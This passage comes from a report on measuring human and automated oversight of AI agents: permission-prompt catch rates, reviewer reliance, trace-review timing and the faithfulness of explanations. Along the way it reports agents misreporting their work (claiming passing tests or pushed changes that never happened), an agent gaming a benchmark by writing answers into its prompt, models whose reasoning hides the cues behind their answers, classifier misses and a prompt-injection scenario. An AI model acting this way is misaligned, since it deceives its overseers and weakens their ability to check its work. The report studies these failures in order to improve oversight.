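The result also applies only to the kind of error planted, so a team that plants only blatant errors won't learn whether reviewers catch dangerous actions that aren't obvious from the request. In an example from *Shall We Approve?*, the agent asks to run a script that came with the project and whose name suggests it checks software dependencies. The script reads a file of secret keys and tries to send it out, but nothing in the command shows this. In the invoice file example from the study by Hossain and colleagues, each part of the request looks acceptable, and only the earlier steps make it wrong.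 When a violation depended on a link across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and the same number with the consequence screen.

Planting errors can also change how closely reviewers pay attention. Someone who approves everything Agent A proposes will be right 99% of the time, so reviewers learn from ordinary experience that checking closely rarely finds a fault. Planting one error per hundred prompts doubles the number of faults they see, and telling them about each one they miss may make them read more carefully. That could be a good reason to keep planting errors permanently, but the catch rate measured this way may not hold after the planting stops. Similarly, half of the requests shown to the volunteers who compared approval screens were violations, so their catch rates of 45% to 76% are probably higher than people would achieve when faults are rare.

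Wu and colleagues also hypothesize that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. They leave testing this to later work, but Anthropic has published some evidence on it.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a planted-error experiment alongside its decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In auto mode, permission prompts mostly disappear, and a separate AI model, called a classifier, checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

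Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode's classifier.

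The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Both stopped the same 137 commands. The classifier also stopped 800 that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

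The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their successes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people as well, so a person reviewing after the classifier would add less protection than the two separate catch rates imply. In this experiment, using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

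Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits the hypothesis from Wu and colleagues, though Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or whether it chose the timing at random. Testers who approved quickly may have got through more prompts, so part of the decline could reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt rather than how tired they were.

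With one decision from each of 1,053 people, chance has little effect on the result, and the 95% interval around the testers' catch rate is about 12% to 16%. It's less clear whether the result carries over to ordinary work. Anthropic sells the product that the result favours, and it published the figures to support a change to that product. The testers had no codebase to protect and would lose nothing by approving a destructive command, so a developer about to wipe a database she is responsible for might read more carefully. But the commands were blatant and the testers knew they were being evaluated, both of which should have made the commands easier to catch. It's also unclear how much the participants knew about commands, since the article calls them professional testers and the caption to its chart calls them developers.

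The experiment also lacks a false override rate. Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier stopped, but not how many harmless prompts either stopped in the same sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would have had a 100% catch rate. Anthropic's earlier post reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. That is reassuring if the later version behaves similarly, but this figure and the catch rate come from different actions and probably different versions of the classifier.

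Anthropic also reports that, in production, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post, but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't show this, because it would be about right if 3% of the agent's actions were faulty. The 39% shows that users are willing to refuse some things, but they can have many more reasons to reject a plan than a command, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure attention.

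The production override rate and the experiment aren't enough to determine how often the agent is at fault. Suppose users override 3% of prompts and catch 13.6% of faulty actions (c). If they never override a sound action, the share of actions that are faulty (e) is 3 ÷ 13.6, or 22%. If c stays at 13.6%, the estimate of e falls from 22% towards zero as the false override rate (f) rises from zero towards 3%. But if users override 3% of actions regardless of whether they are faulty, c must also be 3%, and e could be anything. Even the range from zero to 22% is valid only if people catch ordinary mistakes as often as they catch blatantly dangerous commands.

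The same problem affects automated overrides. Anthropic reports that a classifier has blocked actions in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, and calls this evidence that the classifier works "without slowing legitimate tasks". The number of blocks can't show that, because some or all of the blocks could have stopped legitimate work.

The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking someone to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. How much the 11% matters depends on volume. If agents at a large company run a million commands a week and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the classifier would miss 11 of the 100 dangerous commands.

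Willison worries most about prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. His example is a software package whose documentation tells the agent to use a second package, which steals data, to fetch some files before running the tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This limits the damage from faults that neither people nor classifiers catch.

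Independent tests so far give reason for caution about the 89%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was deliberately ambiguous. It found a miss rate well above the 17% Anthropic had reported for its 52 real actions, largely because the classifier doesn't examine some file edits. In *Shall We Approve?*, auto mode blocked few of the dangerous commands whose harm was not visible in the text, although its classifier ran on another company's model instead of the one Anthropic ships. These tests use harder cases than the 1,053-tester experiment, so they don't contradict it, but they show how much a catch rate depends on the faults in the test.

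Anthropic distinguishes typical review from careful review. Its earlier post says that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode is "arguably a regression", and the August article still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The product's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions. As more users leave it on, the logs will contain fewer human denials, and teams will need to audit the classifier's approvals as they would a person's.

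### Recording what the reviewer would have done alone

A catch rate doesn't show why a reviewer approved a wrong refund. She may have known the right answer but deferred to the agent, or she may not have known it. Better training might help a reviewer who didn't know the answer, but not one who deferred.

Researchers who study decision-support systems ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's advice, so that they can see whether the advice changed it. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) list the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer when each is either right or wrong. The four in which the person and the AI disagree at first are the most informative about reliance.

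| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correctly accepts advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrongly rejects advice |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correctly rejects advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrongly accepts advice |

Schemmer and colleagues, whose work Campagner and colleagues review, built two measures from these counts. When the person's first answer is correct and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps the correct answer. When the first answer is wrong and the advice is correct, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switches to the correct answer. Suppose a reviewer's first answer is right and the agent's is wrong on 40 refunds, and she keeps her answer on 30. Her relative self-reliance is 75%, so she rejects most of the agent's wrong advice. If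 her first answer is wrong and the agent's is right on another 20, and she switches on 5, her relative AI reliance is 25%, so she also rejects most of its correct advice.

An agreement rate, or its complement, an override rate, can't stand in for the quality of reviewers' decisions. Two of the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed show why. Doctors' final answers agreed with the AI at almost the same rate in both, 71% for knee scans and 72% for spinal X-rays. The AI's help halved the odds of an error on the X-rays but hardly changed them on the knee scans, because radiologists who started with a wrong answer usually kept it. When they started wrong and the AI was right, their odds of rejecting its advice were about seven times their odds of accepting it. The X-ray study had only seven orthopaedic doctors and twelve images, so its figures are rough.

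These measures use only the cases where the person and the AI disagree, which may be few. Campagner and colleagues prefer odds ratios calculated over the full sample, which they argue reduce uncertainty, but the information about reliance still comes mostly from the disagreements. They calculate 95% intervals by bootstrapping, or repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the data. A team using this method should resample whole reviewers, not single decisions.

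A low average error rate can also hide a specific weakness. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,440 decisions by 23 experienced trivia players. The players agreed on an answer as a team, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Teams missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.7% of opportunities and let a wrong one mislead them in 1.5%. But when one AI agreed with the team's wrong first answer, teams missed the other's correct suggestion about 60% of the time (the paper gives 60.7% in one place and 57.6% in another). An organisation that has one agent check another's work could have the same problem if the second agent repeats the mistake and the reviewer takes the agreement as confirmation.

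To use these measures on a live refund agent, a team could have the reviewer write down her own decision on a random sample of cases before seeing the agent's. This takes extra time, and committing to an answer first may make her less willing to change it than she would be in normal work. The method also works only when she can decide from the case file alone. She usually can for a refund, but not for a coding job with dozens of steps, because she would have to do most of the job to write down the expected result.

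## Measuring how long it takes to understand an agent's actions

A reviewer judging a coding job with dozens of steps has to work through the trace, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls, results and commentary. The time this takes limits how much agent work a team can supervise. But a short review is good only if the reviewer understood what the agent did.

### Which time to measure

A team can time a review in three ways. Time on screen is how long the trace is open, including time the reviewer spends on other things. Time to a decision runs from when a request appears until the reviewer approves or rejects it. Time to a correct answer runs until the reviewer correctly answers a question about what the agent did, and only this one measures understanding. A reviewer who approves every request unread takes about a second to decide, so she would rank first if the team ranked reviewers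 by time to a decision.

Ordinary logs can provide time on screen and time to a decision. Measuring time to a correct answer requires a test, because someone who already knows the answer has to ask the question.

### Situation awareness

Researchers who study pilots, drivers and medical teams have worked on a similar problem for decades. They measure situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, divided it into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. The table applies these levels to a refund agent handling a complaint about a broken blender from a customer with two recent orders.

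| Level | What the reviewer needs to know | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What happened | Which order did the agent refund, and for how much? |
| Comprehension | Why it happened and what it means | Why did the agent choose that order, and does the refund policy cover it? |
| Projection | What follows | If nobody steps in, could the customer claim a second refund? |

Endsley's test for these levels is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). *Cognitive States Matter*, a study of driving, describes how researchers can pause a simulation at random moments, blank the display and ask questions covering all three levels. In *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, a trial with intensive-care teams, experts identified the session's main goals and the researchers wrote questions to match. One simulated case stopped after about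 five minutes for 13 questions.

*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes another method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which researchers question operators during the task. Operators can still see the display, so researchers measure response latency, the time taken to answer, as well as accuracy. Someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to look, should reply quickly.

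Blanking the screen suits tests of people who watch an agent live and may have to take over immediately, because they will have to act on what they already know. It is less suitable for testing reviewers of finished jobs, who can look things up. For them, the trace should stay visible, and the measured time should include time spent searching it.

*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of these methods, reports good evidence for freezing a task to ask questions about it, as SAGAT does. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions 85.5% of the time, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that used it as intended. Some of the others asked questions only at the end, paused only once or twice, or combined all the answers into one score. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight-simulator experiment, used a single score, the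 number of correct answers to 38 questions asked over six pauses. With a single score, a reviewer who can recount every step but can't predict what will happen next may still score fairly well. The review's figures come from fields other than agent review, so they support the method but don't establish a passing score.

### A test for agent traces

A team can adapt this method to finished agent work in five steps.

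1. Draw real traces at random from recent work, and add some that contain known errors. Don't tell reviewers which ones these are.
2. Write the answers from what happened in the payment system, code or database. The agent's commentary may be wrong.
3. Write questions for all three levels, and include one that asks whether the result is correct. Have someone try them first to make sure that each has one defensible answer.
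4. Start the clock when the trace appears and stop it when the reviewer submits an answer. Set a time limit and record any interruptions.
5. Score the answers without knowing how long they took, and report each level separately.

*AgentStepper* (2026) tested a debugging tool for coding agents. Twelve computer science students and doctoral candidates studied a trace in which an agent added income tracking to a personal finance program and then got stuck repeating the same edit. They had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions, such as which software packages the agent had installed and how its last four changes related to each other. The researchers wrote an expected answer for each question, awarded up to five points for detail, and weighted all questions equally. The median score was 64% for people using ordinary logs and 67% for people using the tool.

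The same participants then had 12 minutes to find a bug in each of two other agents. People with ordinary logs succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts, and people with the tool in 6 of 10. In one case, the agent received a message that its code change had succeeded, but the change had never reached the code. The tool showed the actual changes, so users could see the mismatch. These numbers are small and the tasks involved different agents, but a test made up only of questions about what happened would have shown almost no benefit from the tool.

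Wrong answers and timeouts can also distort the average time. Suppose ten reviewers have five minutes each to answer a question about a refund. Six answer correctly, after 90, 120, 150, 180, 200 and 240 seconds. Two answer wrongly, after 60 and 80 seconds, and two run out of time. The average for the eight who answered is 140 seconds, but this includes the two quick wrong answers. The average for the six correct answers is 163 seconds, but this leaves out the four reviewers who had the most trouble with the trace.

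It is better to count all four failures as taking longer than 300 seconds. The median time to a correct answer is then 220 seconds, and 60% of reviewers answered correctly within the limit. If fewer than half do, the median can't be calculated, and the team should report only the percentage.

Averaging only the correct answers can even make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose a clearer trace lets the two people who ran out of time answer correctly after 290 seconds each. The average for correct answers rises from 163 to 195 seconds, which wrongly suggests that the trace became harder to understand. Reporting the median with the share of correct answers avoids this error, because the median stays at 220 seconds and the share rises from 60% to 80%.

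### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people review finished agent work. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies, and the third had new participants.

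The first study looked at how people supervise the agent with its existing display, which lists its steps, summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once. The agent and its user together got 1 of 9 completed pizza orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which recorded three items added to the cart when the cart contained only two.

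In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three new types of summary of the agent's work. A flowchart showed the steps, a citation view linked sentences to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With each type of summary, each participant saw three answers, two of which were faulty.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on faulty answers | Mean time on faulty answers | Correct verdicts on all answers | Mean time on all answers |
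|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 s | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 294 s | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 542 s | 77% | 525 s |

The specification produced the most accurate verdicts, but choosing the summary with the shortest review time would have meant rejecting it. More time didn't always mean better judgement, though. People spent longer on faulty answers with the flowchart than with the citation view, and caught fewer errors. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The comparison is only exploratory, because each summary came with different tasks and some may have been harder. The times also include thinking aloud and typing a reason.

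In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the original display with a new interface they had built around the specification. With each interface, every participant judged two correct and two faulty answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers balanced the order and the tasks between the interfaces. The number of faulty answers participants identified can be inferred from the published averages.

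| Result | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 73% | 77% |
| Faulty answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Mean time when the error was found | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean time when the error was missed | 252 s | 234 s |
| Mean confidence when the error was found | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Mean confidence when the error was missed | 3.6 | 4.8 |

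The small rise in correct verdicts came entirely from sound answers. Participants wrongly rejected two of the 24 sound answers with the original interface and none with the new one. They missed 11 of the 24 faulty answers with each interface, but with the new one they were more confident in their verdicts when they missed an error than when they found one.

The estimates are very uncertain because the study had so few participants. Each effect is given as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the data. For overall time, the estimate was −0.29, with a 95% interval from −1.95 to 1.26, so the new interface could have made people much faster or much slower. For accuracy, it was 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94. People found errors faster, but the interval for that effect also includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence about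 missed errors barely excludes zero, running from 0.01 to 1.88. That calculation treats the verdicts as independent, although one participant could contribute two.

The interface's design may explain the added confidence. It put a green tick beside each requirement recorded as met in the agent's own trace. The researchers prepared these ticks by hand from the trace, so any requirement it wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. A reviewer could therefore check the list quickly, see every requirement ticked and approve a wrong answer.

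Review time was a poor indicator of whether someone had found the error. With the original interface, people who missed an error took 19 seconds less on average than those who found one, and with the new interface they took about 5 seconds more. Individual times varied far more, with standard deviations of 60 to 93 seconds. A team therefore can't treat a four-minute review as evidence that the reviewer understood the work.

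The study's time limit probably brought the averages closer together. A timer turned red after five minutes, and the experimenter reminded anyone who didn't notice. Without the limit, some people might have kept looking and found more errors. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which several said they wouldn't do in everyday life. Ordinary reviews might therefore be quicker and less accurate.

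### Tests of other trace viewers

Two other studies found larger gains in speed, and accuracy also rose in both. Each tested a tool built by its own authors.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people questions about four agent runs lasting 19 to 40 minutes. The agent trained an image classifier in two of the runs and improved a prompt for medical questions in the other two. Each participant studied one run of each kind, one in the AgentGUI interface and the other in the agent's standard dashboard, and answered 14 or 15 questions per run. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and gave participants five minutes to explore each one. Participants took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard.

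One participant's score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gain. The biggest time savings were on questions about how long the agent had spent on each activity and what files it had produced, which a good display can show directly. The quiz also told participants where to find the relevant information. The result therefore mainly shows that people could look things up faster, and is weaker evidence of whether they would notice a problem nobody had asked about. This matters because one of the runs had a serious problem. The agent had written the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions, and it scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test.

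The study also shows why a team should try out its questions and check its timings. Zhao and colleagues later found that one question had no correct answer, and they had to accept more answers to two others. They also dropped a time of 833 seconds from a participant who had been interrupted. That time would have added nearly a minute to the participant's average across 15 questions.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's steps as a branching diagram. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten traces, half shown in VibeTrace and half as the agent's normal terminal output. A second version of the questionnaire swapped which traces appeared in which format. People took an average of 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and about 100 seconds with the terminal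 output, and they answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the terminal output.

This difference is larger and clearer than the one in the Microsoft study, but the task was easier. Each trace covered only part of a session. Some questions were about where an error was or what had caused it, so participants knew there was an error to find, and the correct answer was among the options. In the Microsoft study, people had to decide for themselves whether anything was wrong, and they missed nearly half of the faulty answers. One question per trace also can't show whether someone understood the rest of it.

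Both studies include wrong answers in their average times, so the averages measure how long people took to give any answer, not just a correct one. This doesn't undermine their conclusions, because accuracy rose as time fell. If accuracy had fallen, the shorter times could have meant only that people were guessing sooner.

Understanding can also improve without getting faster. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 18 people a language model's written reasoning on a puzzle, a sum and a reading question. Two visual layouts divided the reasoning into labelled phases, and a third condition showed the plain text. With no time limit, participants wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy when they used the visual layouts, but they were not significantly faster. When they estimated how much of the reasoning was spent on checking, their median error fell from 14.6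 percentage points to 0.3, but the layouts displayed that share, so this improvement shows only that people could read it. Almost everyone judged the model's answers correctly in every condition because the problems were easy.

### Approvals too fast to be reviews

Raw review time can sometimes show that a reviewer didn't read all of a request, even though it can't show that they understood the action. Suppose a team assumes that nobody reads faster than 400 words a minute, which is faster than most adults read. A 120-word refund request would then take at least 18 seconds to read, so a reviewer who approves it after three seconds hasn't read all of it.

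In the earlier example log, developers approved 1,940 permission prompts. If 1,200 of those approvals came faster than anyone could read the request, at least about 62% were not full reviews. The share could be higher, because a reviewer can leave a request open for a minute without looking at it.

The team should count only text that is new to the reviewer. Many requests repeat the same wording, and someone who has approved fifty of them may need to read only the name and the amount. She may also have read the plan before the request appeared. The check would still miss many careless approvals of short commands. For example, a command that deletes a folder takes a second to read, but working out what the folder contains could take several minutes.

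The check is also more useful if nobody treats it as a target. If the software makes reviewers wait 18 seconds before they can approve, every approval will pass the check, whether or not the reviewer has read the request.

### How much work one reviewer can supervise

A team can also use review times to estimate how many reviewers it needs. At the 233 seconds that participants averaged with the original Magentic-UI display, reviewing 1,000 results takes about 65 hours. The new interface would save about three of those hours. If each reviewer can concentrate on this work for 20 hours a week, 1,000 results a week would need just over three reviewers. The 65-hour estimate assumes that reviewers perform like the study's participants, who missed many faulty results.

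Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can operate. The same formula works for agents:

maximum agents per person = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent can work before it needs a person, and attention time is how long the person then spends on it. If an agent works for 15 minutes (900 seconds) and then needs 233 seconds of review, the reviewer has time to review 900 ÷ 233, or about 3.9, other agents while it works. Adding the agent itself gives 4.9, so one person could review four agents without keeping any of them waiting, but not quite five.

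The result assumes that run time and review time are independent, although longer runs usually take longer to review. *Atlas* (2026), a study of a tool for reviewing long research runs, used 28 runs that lasted 83.9 minutes on average. At 233 seconds of review per run, the formula would allow more than 22 agents per person. But those runs contained an average of 170 artifacts, such as retrieved papers, and nobody could check that many in under four minutes.

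The AgentGUI study gives a more realistic estimate for someone who needs to know a run in detail. Its four runs lasted 25.5 minutes on average. Answering 15 questions at 90 seconds each takes 22.5 minutes, so one person could supervise about two agents. At the standard dashboard's 145 seconds per question, answering takes about 36 minutes, longer than most of the runs, and the limit falls to 1.7 agents. Reviewers may not need to answer all 15 questions in practice, but these figures show how quickly capacity shrinks when they have to understand more than the final result.

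The formula also assumes that no agent finishes while the reviewer is busy with another agent's result. In practice, some results have to wait. With four agents, if run times and review times are exponentially distributed with means of 15 minutes and 233 seconds, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about three minutes per result. The formula leaves out breaks, the time a reviewer needs to remember what each agent was doing, and any extra work after she rejects a result.

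More seriously, it counts a careless review the same as a careful one. Halving the attention time from 233 to 117 seconds raises the limit from 4.9 agents to 8.7, even if the reviewer got faster by no longer checking for errors. It also treats unattended time only as a benefit. If a refund agent sends a wrong payment in its second minute, nobody will look at it for another 13 minutes, and the money may be gone by then.

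## Measuring the quality of explanations

A reviewer who can't spend twenty minutes on a trace has to rely on the agent's own account of its work. That account may be the agent's final report, its answer when someone later asks why it acted, or its chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts). A single "explainability score" for these accounts can combine at least five different properties.

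| Property | What it measures | Basic score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How much of what the agent did appears in its account | Logged actions reported ÷ all logged actions |
| Faithfulness | Whether the account reports what drove the behaviour | Cases where the account acknowledges an influence ÷ cases where that influence changed the behaviour |
| Simulatability | How well a reader can predict the agent's other decisions | (Accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without) |
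| Monitorability | How well a monitor reading the reasoning can detect a property of the behaviour | Share of cases with the property that it detects × share of other cases that it clears |
| Reader satisfaction | What readers think of the account | Questionnaire score from 0 to 100 |

Averaging these scores hides the most important problem for a team to see, which is that readers can be satisfied with unfaithful explanations. An agent that scores 95% for satisfaction and 25% for faithfulness has the same average as one that scores 60% for both, even though its explanations usually leave out the real reason.

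### Completeness and accuracy

Suppose a refund agent's log lists 20 actions that changed something, such as payments, emails and edits to customer records, after it finishes a batch of work. The agent's report includes 17 of them, plus a confirmation email it never sent.

completeness = 17 ÷ 20 = 85%

accuracy = 17 ÷ 18 = 94%

Neither number shows whether the three missing actions mattered. All three could be internal notes, or one could be a change to the bank account that receives a customer's refunds. The team should therefore classify actions by consequence beforehand and also report completeness for high-consequence actions alone. If the log contains four such actions and the report omits one, that figure is 75%.

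To run this test, someone lists the actions recorded in the payment system and the database, looks for each one in the report, and then checks every claim in the report against the same records. The team needs a rule for claims that cover several actions. "Updated the customer's details" could match one edit or six, and the choice of rule can change the score a lot.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, show how much such rules matter. They compared coding agents' final messages with the logs of 5,115 sessions from the *SWE-chat* collection. On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. But the logs include every file the agent read and every search it ran, which few developers would want listed. Each claim could also match only one action, so a message with the median four claims could match at most 7% of the actions in a session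 with the median 59. The 9.4% figure therefore mostly reflects how short the messages were.

For their second measure, which does not use the matching rule, a language model read only the report and tried to list the types of action behind it, such as reading, writing or running commands. The F1 score is 1 for a perfect list and falls when the list misses actions or adds false ones. The average was 0.20, so the reports gave little idea of how the agents had worked.

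Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked 99 claims by hand and found a supporting action in the log for only 36. One agent reported that all tests had passed, when it had only searched the test files. Another reported sending its changes to the shared repository, but the last action in its log was a check of what had changed. The 99 claims came from a sample balanced across a model's verdicts, so 36% is not the accuracy of agents' reports in general.

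The model that produced those verdicts agreed with the human coder on 55 of the 99 claims, only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It judged 66 of the claims supported, and most of its errors favoured the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusion from its estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. A team that wants a model to check its agents' reports should first test the model against hand-checked claims.

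Incomplete reports were almost as common in sessions that went well as in sessions that went badly. The share of actions left out was 1.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 2.5) where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The claim of no dependence in the paper's abstract is slightly too strong, but a difference that small wouldn't help anyone pick out the work that needs correcting.

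The study also compared reports with the plans that agents stated beforehand. It reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types. Its "repair index" is the share of the report's sequence that appears in order in the plan, minus the share that appears in order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It does only the first two but reports doing all three. The whole report matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log, so the index is 0.33.

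Across 2,327 sessions the median index was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the work. The index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Some of that rise follows from the definition. When the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index can't be above zero. Still, in the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, the reports resembled the plan more than the work. A reviewer who knows the plan changed should check the report's claims about planned steps first.

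### Finding the decisions that matter

Counting omissions is easier than finding the ones a user would care about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find consequential decisions in coding work and point to the evidence for them. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each.

In the first part, the researchers deleted requirements from a task document, and the model had to find behaviour in the finished code that the document no longer specified. In the second, they changed five behaviours in each program while keeping its existing tests passing. One change replaced a scoring rule that required an exact match with one that accepted answers with a similar meaning, which alters what the score means. The third part used real coding sessions in which the developer later objected to one of the agent's decisions.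 The model received only the session up to the objection and had to identify the decision.

With the ordinary session record, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the real sessions. When they used a tool that Sun and colleagues built to group evidence by activity, they did so in 37% to 61%. Longer records were harder for the models. Without the tool, the average for three of them fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third.

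Finding the evidence didn't guarantee understanding it. With the tool, one model found correct evidence in 58% of sessions, up from 54% without it, but its descriptions of the decisions matched the reference answers slightly less well. Other language models graded those descriptions, which adds some uncertainty.

The real sessions include only decisions that drew an objection, so the benchmark can't measure how well models find decisions that nobody noticed. The paper gives five worked cases in which the tool revealed a hidden problem, including test data that had leaked into training and a connection check that had only reread saved responses. It does not test whether human reviewers make better decisions with the tool. For now, the results suggest that a team shouldn't count on a second model to supply what an agent's report leaves out.

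### Faithfulness

An agent's report can list all its actions correctly and still give the wrong reason for them. Nobody can read the real reason directly from a model, so researchers create one and check whether the explanation mentions it. They add a cue to the input, such as a suggested answer, and proceed in four steps.

1. Run the task without the cue and record the decision.
2. Run it again with the cue.
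3. Keep only the cases where the decision changed to match the cue.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases acknowledge the cue's influence.

Suppose a team adds a note to 200 refund requests saying that a manager usually approves this type of claim. The agent changes 60 refusals to approvals and cites the note as a reason in 24 of those explanations. Its faithfulness on this cue is 24 ÷ 60, or 40%. The other 140 requests don't count because the note didn't change the agent's decision, so the explanation needn't mention it.

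Agents can also change their answers by chance. If the agent would have changed 10 of the 200 decisions anyway, up to 10 of the 60 explanations could be faithful without mentioning the note. Repeating the runs without the cue shows how often answers change by chance. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a medical coding example in which the model never produced a particular diagnosis code in 20 runs without the cue. When it produced that code after seeing the user's guess, the cue was almost certainly responsible. In the runs shown in the paper, the model was told to hide the cue, but its reasoning kept returning to the user's guess.

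The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Richard Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length did not indicate faithfulness. Models rewarded in training for exploiting the cues mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. The models studied are now well out of date.

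Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, including DeepSeek-R1 itself. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a cue and once with each of six types of cue, including a user's suggested answer, hidden data about the answer and information obtained unethically. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgment of the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It averaged 53.9% for a user's suggestion and 35.5% for cues that appealed to consistency.

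A keyword search found acknowledgments of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning, compared with about 28.6% of the answers they gave the user. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but answers may also omit it because they are much shorter than the reasoning. Either way, a team that measures faithfulness on the full reasoning can't apply the result to the short report its reviewers read.

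The scoring method can change the result too. Young reports that three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the cue was an answer suggested by the user, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. A small difference between two agents therefore means little unless both were scored with the same validated method.

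Even a perfect score covers only the influences the testers thought to add. An agent that always admits to following a manager's note might never mention that it treats long complaints more generously than short ones.

### Simulatability

If an agent explains well why it refused one refund, a reviewer should be able to predict what it will do with a similar one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. The counterfactual version is harder to pass by accident, because an explanation that only repeats the decision doesn't help the reader predict the new output.

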